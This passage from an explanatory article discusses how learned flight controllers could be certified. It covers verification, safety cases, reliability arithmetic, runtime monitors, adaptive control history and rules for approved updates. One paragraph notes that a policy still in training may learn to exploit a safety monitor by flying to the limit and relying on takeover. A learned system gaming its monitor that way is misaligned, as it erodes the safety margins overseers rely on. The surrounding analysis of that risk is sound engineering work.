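Engineers want to prove that the rudder moves at most 3.5 degrees for any drift x from 0 to 2 metres. They can start by bounding each part of the formula separately. The first part is at most 4 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the total is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, because the two parts never take those values at the same drift. So the engineers split the range at x = 1. From 0 to 1 metre, the second part is 0 and the rudder moves 2x degrees, which is at most 2. From 1 to 2 metres, the rudder moves x + 1 degrees, which is at most 3. The limit therefore holds for every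 drift in the range.

Each unit of such a network can be on or off, so verifying a network with n units could require checking up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification programs stay practical by ruling out large groups of cases at once.

The best-known early subject of neural-network verification was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers had calculated the right advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to reproduce the table. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.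 They proved several properties and found a counterexample to at least one. Some checks took more than a day.

ACAS Xu was an unusually convenient case because each network had only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, and the right answers were already in the table. An image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can define "a runway in light rain" as a range of values for each pixel.

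Verification programs have since become much faster. The field's annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but entrants had to prove only that very small changes to a few pixels would not alter its answer. Researchers have proved richer properties mainly for small networks with few inputs, for example that a controller always brings a drone back to steady flight from anywhere in a given region. Another Stanford team verified a camera-based controller for taxiing by replacing the camera with a second network, which generated runway images from the aircraft's position. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate. Vision-language-action models have billions of weights, and nobody seems to have published a proof of any useful property for one.

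### Why the property has to come first

Tate and colleagues note that any proof from a verification program, even a perfect one, depends on the original description of the required behaviour. This is a serious limitation for learned skills. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that arguably the most important reason to use machine learning is that engineers can't write the desired behaviour as explainable logic.

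Engineers can state some of what a safe landing requires. In theory, they can divide any claim about dependable behaviour into claims about what must never happen and claims about what must eventually happen. "The policy never commands more than 5 degrees of bank below 20 feet" is a claim of the first kind. Proving it would rule out one way of striking a wing on the ground, but a policy that never moved the controls would satisfy it too. "The aeroplane touches down safely" is a claim of the second kind. To prove it, engineers would also need an accurate mathematical description of the aeroplane, the wind and the ground.

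*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes FRET, a NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic. This exposes vague or contradictory requirements, but it can't supply one that nobody has thought of, such as how long to let the aeroplane float before abandoning the landing. Proof can therefore put firm limits around a tacit skill, while tests and examiners must still judge the quality of the flying inside those limits.

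### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 calls for in driverless cars, can bring the three kinds of evidence together. The National Academies recommend giving prominence to assumptions about the environment, since a claim may be true only while they hold. Part of a case for a learned crosswind landing might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could still be wrong |
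|---|---|---|
| In approved winds, the policy fails on at most one landing in 10,000 | 30,000 landings in a row without a failure | The winds in service may differ from those in the tests |
| It never commands more than 5 degrees of bank below 20 feet | Proof | The altimeter may give the wrong height |
| It copes with the loss of a sensor | Examiners switch off sensors during test flights | Two sensors may fail in a combination nobody tried |
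| A separate monitor abandons the landing before a limit is reached | Proof and tests | The limits may be badly chosen |

The argument has to show how much the claims support one another. It would be tempting to multiply the failure rates of the policy and the monitor, but they may both fail in the same difficult gust. Littlewood and John Rushby found a safer calculation, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calls "pure arithmetic". Let a be the policy's failure rate, and let b be the probability that the monitor has any fault at all. In the worst case, a faulty monitor fails every time the policy does, so

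chance that both fail on one landing ≤ a × b

Testing can estimate the probability that the learned policy fails, and because the monitor is simple, proof can help to reduce the probability that it is imperfect. If the policy's probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 and the assessors are 99 per cent sure that the monitor is perfect, the combined probability of failure is 1 in a million, 100 times lower than for the policy alone. To reach one in a billion, the assessors would have to be 99.999 per cent sure. A perfect monitor must have the right limits as well as the right code. It also needs a safe alternative to switch to, and an unnecessary switch just above the runway could cause an accident.

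A monitor that corrects errors can also hide evidence of them. On the Boeing 787, the software that sends out the aircraft's position checked for misaligned data packets and corrected them. Tate and colleagues report that nobody monitored these corrections during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. If a monitor intervenes to prevent a learned policy from failing, engineers should count the intervention as a failure of the policy.

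In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) condense all the evidence into one number. They score each activity, take a weighted average out of 100, and call anything from 80 to 90 "strong assurance". The method is only for level D software, whose failures have minor effects. Using it for anything more critical would be dangerous, because high scores can offset a fatal weakness. With equal weights, a system that scored 100 for three processes and 40 for verification would average 85, which counts as strong assurance. In a safety case, by contrast, an assessor could reject the claim that the verification was meant to support and every claim that depends on it.

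A safety case does not determine how much evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues list the evidence a frozen network needs, from data quality to tests of the final software, but do not say how much each level of risk requires.

### Do explanations count as evidence?

An explanation of a network's decision can support one part of the safety case, the claim that good test results will carry over to new conditions. Some software highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the decision, which may indicate whether the policy relies on cues that will also be present at other airports.

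Engineers also have to test the software that produces the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some widely used explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the image, so their output depended little on what the network had learned. Engineers can use an explanation that passes such checks to decide where to look for failures, but they still need just as many failure-free hours to support a given failure rate.

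## Can a certified system go on learning?

A certified system can go on learning if engineers train each new version on the ground, freeze it and check it before it flies. It can also adjust a few numbers in flight if engineers have verified every permitted setting beforehand. Nobody has yet shown how to certify an aircraft that rewrites its own skill in service, and EASA's draft rules exclude all learning in operation.

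### What an update does to the evidence

When programmers change ordinary flight software, they trace which requirements and code the change affects, then retest those parts. Retraining a network can change nearly every weight, so engineers can't be sure that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same. Wang and colleagues limited the change during fleet practice by updating only the part of their model that produces movements, but that part has about 300 million parameters.

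Engineers can rerun simulated landings on a new version overnight and repeat any proof about the network in hours or days, but they can't rerun the old version's time in service. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a failure. By the 3/N rule, this supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per hour, but only for the version that flew those hours. When the airline installs a retrained policy, the count restarts at zero unless somebody can justify carrying part of it over.

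Frequent updates make this much worse. Wang and colleagues' central computer sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. If a fleet of 16 robots received a new policy every ten minutes, each version would run for at most 2.7 robot-hours, which is only enough to support a claimed failure rate of about one an hour.

Even a frozen release may not stay in use long enough for its safety to be established. A driverless-car fleet that covers two million miles a week would take 2.6 years to drive the 275 million miles that RAND calculated are needed to show, from deaths alone, that a version is as safe as human drivers. An operator that updates more often than that cannot show this for any one version.

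Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem, because operating conditions change even if the policy doesn't. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, recommends drift monitoring, in which operators compare in-service inputs and outputs with those from training. It also finds that practical guidance remains vague for the phase once a system is in service.

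### Carrying evidence over to a similar version

Engineers could credit a new version with all of the old version's operating hours or with none. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows what an assessor can claim between these extremes.

Suppose the old policy fails on a known fraction p of landings, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. As with the expert's belief discussed earlier, the cautious assumption is that the new policy always fails if this confidence is misplaced. The chance of failure on the next landing is therefore at most

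c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99 per cent, this comes to about 1 in 100. If the new version then completes 100 landings without a failure, the figure falls to about 1.4 in 10,000. If the assessor was only 90 per cent confident, it falls to about 5 in 10,000 after the same 100 landings.

The assessor's confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network. An operator that relied only on its history of harmless updates would need about 300 in a row to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that no more than one update in 100 makes the policy worse. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, and a policy that is no worse on average may still be worse in particular conditions, such as at one windy airport.

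Littlewood and colleagues showed that it is optimistic for engineers to use their belief about the old version's failure rate as their starting belief about the new one, even if the new version is certain to be better. Suppose the old policy was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one landing in ten. Engineers then make a change that would reduce a failure rate of one in ten to one in 100, and the new policy completes 100 landings without a failure.

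The change made the policy safer but also made its fault harder to find. A policy that fails one time in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of passing such a test, whereas one that fails one time in ten would almost never pass. The remaining chance of failure is therefore about 3 in 1,000, but an engineer who used the shortcut would put it at about 3 in a million.

Evidence also loses value when the surroundings change, even if the policy stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a driverless car that has operated through a winter and now faces summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of its winter driving and 9 per cent of its summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer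 ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. These figures depend on the beliefs they chose. They left software updates for later work.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose using each period of safe operation to justify a larger one, which gives staged release a statistical basis. The operator still needs other grounds for believing that the earliest flights are safe, and must update the safety case as evidence comes in. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says the safety argument must never become invalid after release, and recommends revising the argument when a safety indicator is breached, before the risk becomes unreasonable.

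### A monitor that works for every version

Runtime assurance avoids part of the problem by relying on evidence about something that doesn't change. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the basic idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). At every step, perhaps 50 times a second, the system does the following:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a position for the elevator.
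2. A monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, and calculates whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over one step later.
3. If it could, a switch passes the learned command to the controls. If not, the switch connects the backup.
4. The backup, which engineers have verified by ordinary methods, flies the aircraft away from the danger.
5. The switch returns control only when the aircraft is well clear of the limit. Otherwise it might flick back and forth between the two controllers.

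Take a guard that must keep an aeroplane at least 100 metres above the ground. If the aeroplane is sinking at w metres per second, the backup takes t seconds to respond and can then accelerate the aeroplane upwards at a metres per second squared, the guard has to switch at

height = 100 + w × t + w²/(2a) + margin

Suppose the aeroplane is sinking at 20 metres per second (w), the backup takes 0.5 seconds to respond (t), and the pull-up acceleration is 5 metres per second squared (a). The aeroplane loses 10 metres before the backup responds and 40 metres in the pull-up. With a margin of 20 metres, the guard switches at 170 metres. If the aeroplane is sinking at 5 metres per second, the guard switches at 125 metres.

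The margin has to allow for the worst action the learned controller could take during the half-second delay. If it can accelerate the aeroplane downwards at 5 metres per second squared, the sink rate reaches 22.5 metres per second and the total loss of height rises from 50 metres to just over 61. That leaves about 9 metres of the margin for errors in the altimeter and in the model of the pull-up.

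This calculation does not depend on what the controller has learned, so engineers could retrain the policy every night and the proof would still hold, as long as the aeroplane and the backup stayed the same. But the backup must always be able to perform its pull-up. It cannot do so when the aeroplane is close to stalling, so the monitor must also protect against low airspeed.

### Runtime assurance in practice

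ASTM International published a standard for this arrangement, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard adds an input manager that checks the sensor data before the monitor uses them. The monitor, switch and backup have to meet the level of assurance required for the danger involved, while the complex function they surround can meet a lower one.

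The US Air Force has used similar protection on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot does not recover in time, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5g. It waits until the last moment so that it does not interfere with low flying. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

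DARPA tested learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Because the X-62A can imitate aeroplanes that handle badly, it automatically disconnected the experimental controls and restored the ordinary ones if it exceeded set limits. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the learned controller, though DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. These protections probably help explain how the teams could keep changing flight-critical software between flights.

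The final safeguard on those flights was a person with a pilot's tacit skill. Alves and colleagues note that current safety assurance generally relies on an automated function handing control to a human when something goes wrong. An aircraft with nobody on board needs an automatic backup that can replace that person, at least until the aircraft reaches safety.

### Safety nets for neural networks

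A system can also override a network in just the cases where engineers know it is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. As with ACAS Xu, a large table already held the right advice, and the network was meant to save memory.

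The researchers trained a small network to reproduce the table and then ran it on every entry. Wherever it gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a second, much smaller table called the safety net. The system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The best networks got at least 97 per cent of entries right. The combined system took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table for turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents.

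This method suits a network that engineers expect to update, because a computer can repeat the whole check on each new version and build a new safety net. Even a poor network becomes safe, though it needs a larger safety net. But the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real aircraft is nearly always between them. An earlier version of the method divided the possible situations more coarsely and checked whole regions instead of points.

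The method also needs a complete table of right answers, which is a larger obstacle for tacit skill. If engineers described a landing by seven quantities with 50 values each, the table would have about 780 billion entries. No pilot could fill them in, and if such a table already existed, engineers would not need to learn the skill from pilots.

### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor can prevent only dangers that engineers can state and the vehicle can sense. An aircraft can easily measure its height above the ground, but a monitor that kept driverless cars from passing school buses would have to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing. Such a monitor would probably need its own learned vision system, which would raise the same certification problems.

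It also needs a safe fallback. The guard in the example would never let the aeroplane land, so engineers would have to replace it near the runway with limits on sink rate, bank and position, and use climbing away as the fallback. If the engines take five seconds to reach full thrust and the aeroplane is sinking at 3 metres per second, it could lose 15 metres before it starts to climb. Below that height, climbing away may not keep the wheels from touching the ground, which may be harmless on the runway but dangerous on the grass beside it.

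Even rare takeovers can remove the benefit of a learned skill. Suppose a policy lands better than a conventional autopilot only in strong gusts, which occur on 2 per cent of landings. A monitor that switched to the backup on only those landings would remove the entire benefit. This might well happen, because gusts push the aeroplane towards the limits that trigger a takeover. Engineers could widen those limits, but only as far as the backup can still recover the aeroplane.

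If the policy continues to train, the monitor also changes what the policy learns. For example, if training rewards short landings and the monitor prevents every crash, the policy may learn to fly right up to the limit and rely on the monitor to take over. Engineers can penalise each takeover, but too large a penalty would make the policy overly cautious.

### Sixty years of adaptive flight control

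Self-adjusting aircraft controls are older than modern machine learning. In the 1960s, NASA's X-15 rocket plane flew from dense air into almost none, so the same movement of a control surface had very different effects at different points in a flight. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller. It kept raising its gain, the amount it moved the controls for a given error, until it detected a slight oscillation, and then lowered the gain.

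On 15 November 1967, that aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controls then began to oscillate in pitch and the adaptive system failed to reduce its gain. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The trouble had begun with an electrical disturbance and a drift off heading, so adaptation was only one of the causes.

Aircraft makers mostly adopted gain scheduling instead. Engineers choose control gains in advance for many combinations of speed and altitude, store them in a table and test them. The aircraft changes its behaviour in flight but uses only settings that have already been examined.

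NASA returned to learning in flight in the 2000s with a modified F-15, whose neural network adjusted the controls as it flew. In a 2007 paper, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes described flights in which the computer froze one of the two moving tail surfaces, to imitate a jammed control, while the pilot flew in formation. With the network active, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilots tended to over-correct in roll and set off an oscillation. An adaptive controller can therefore improve one part of the handling and worsen another, even when it works as designed.

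In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA found no agreed process for approving adaptive software and inadequate methods for showing that its learning would remain stable and settle quickly enough. Engineers also had no agreed measure of how well it should perform in abnormal conditions. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), by Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, Darren Cofer and colleagues, traced the conflict between adaptation and civil certification to the assumption that engineers completely specify and verify the right behaviour before the aircraft enters service.

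Adaptation fits that assumption better if it can change only a few numbers within fixed bounds. Suppose an autopilot multiplies its drift correction by an adjustable number k, and at each step

new drift = (1 − 0.5k) × old drift

If engineers restrict k to between 0.8 and 1.8, the factor in brackets is at most 0.6. Drift therefore shrinks by at least 40 per cent at every step, whatever value of k the aircraft has learned. Engineers can certify the whole range without knowing which value each aircraft will use.

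Real aircraft are harder to analyse, because roll, pitch and yaw affect one another. A controller can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable if it moves between settings too quickly, so engineers also have to limit the rate of change. The drone controller Neural-Fly adjusts 12 numbers. If each could take only five values, they would form about 244 million combinations, and engineers would have to rely on proof rather than testing for most of them.

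### Approving changes in advance

Larger changes could follow a plan that the regulator approves with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has had explicit legal authority to do this since December 2022. Its guidance of December 2024 divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make.
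- The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination.

If the maker follows the plan, it doesn't need a new application for each change, but the device has to keep its intended use. A plan can include both changes that are the same on every device and local changes that differ between hospitals or patients.

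A similar plan for a landing policy might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every three months on new runways, with the same sensors and wind limits. Each version would have to pass the old tests and a set of new, unseen ones, without doing worse in any range of wind speeds. Raising the wind limit would fall outside the plan and need fresh approval.

The regulator would then be approving a procedure instead of a policy, so the tests in the plan have to catch harmful versions reliably. Suppose one retrained version in ten is harmful and the tests catch 95 per cent of these. A manufacturer that trains ten versions will release an average of 0.05 harmful ones, and one that trains 1,000 will release an average of five. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs stricter tests than a plan for rare ones. It also needs new test cases each time, just as a licensing exam needs new questions.

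The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if the system goes on learning after approval, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This provision does not directly apply to aircraft, because the act leaves them mostly to aviation law. Future aviation rules must take account of some of the act's requirements, but not this provision.

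In aviation, EASA lets qualified design organisations approve minor changes themselves, meaning those with no appreciable effect on airworthiness. A retrained landing policy is unlikely to count as minor. Under a plan approved in advance, regulators would have to trust these organisations with changes that could destroy an aircraft. Experience with medical software is only limited evidence for doing this, because a doctor can often review the software's recommendation before acting on it.

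### Four ways to let a fleet learn

An operator can combine these methods in different ways, with different consequences for the regulator and for accident investigators:

| Arrangement | What the regulator approves | What investigators need | Who answers for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen policy per fleet | One set of weights and its operational domain | The version and the recorded inputs | The manufacturer, through a new approval |
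| Fleet updates in batches | Each release, or the procedure for making releases | The same, plus the data and tests behind that release | The manufacturer for the content, the airline for correct installation |
| Individual adaptation within fixed bounds | The policy, the rule that adjusts it and every permitted setting | The same as for a frozen policy, plus that aircraft's settings at each moment | The manufacturer for the rule and bounds, the airline for maintenance |
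| Unrestricted individual learning | The learning process, since there is no final policy to test | The aircraft's weights at the time and the experience that produced them | Unsettled |

A frozen policy is the easiest to investigate after an accident. Engineers can replay the recorded inputs through an identical copy, changing one input at a time to see what would have prevented the accident.

When updates come in batches, investigators first have to establish which version was flying. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes robots that may run different versions at once. Wang and colleagues' system numbers each snapshot of its training data, and a similar system in aviation would let investigators trace a fault to the recordings that led to it. They could also replay the accident through the previous version to see whether the update had caused it.

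Individual adaptation within bounds adds little to what an aircraft must record. Storing 12 numbers 50 times a second takes about 9 megabytes an hour. But adaptation can hide a developing fault. If an actuator wears out slowly, the controller may compensate until it reaches its bound, then suddenly be unable to compensate any further. Airlines would therefore have to inspect an aircraft when a setting drifts towards its limit.

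An airliner's certificate of airworthiness depends on the aircraft conforming to an approved design, and unrestricted learning conflicts with that requirement. An aircraft that had retrained its own landing policy would no longer match any design a regulator had examined. A runtime monitor could still enforce some limits, but the quality of the aircraft's flying within them would not be certified.

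Crash investigators might also be unable to recover the exact policy the aircraft was using. A full copy of a model such as π0.5 takes up more than 7 gigabytes, so an aircraft could not easily store one after every change. Investigators could try to recreate the weights by repeating the training, but parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting small differences can grow.

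Responsibility would be equally hard to assign. The manufacturer wrote the learning rule, the airline chose the routes that supplied the experience, and nobody reviewed the result. European law partly settles who pays. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can remain liable for software changes within its control. The directive deals with compensation but gives regulators no way to approve what the aircraft will learn next.
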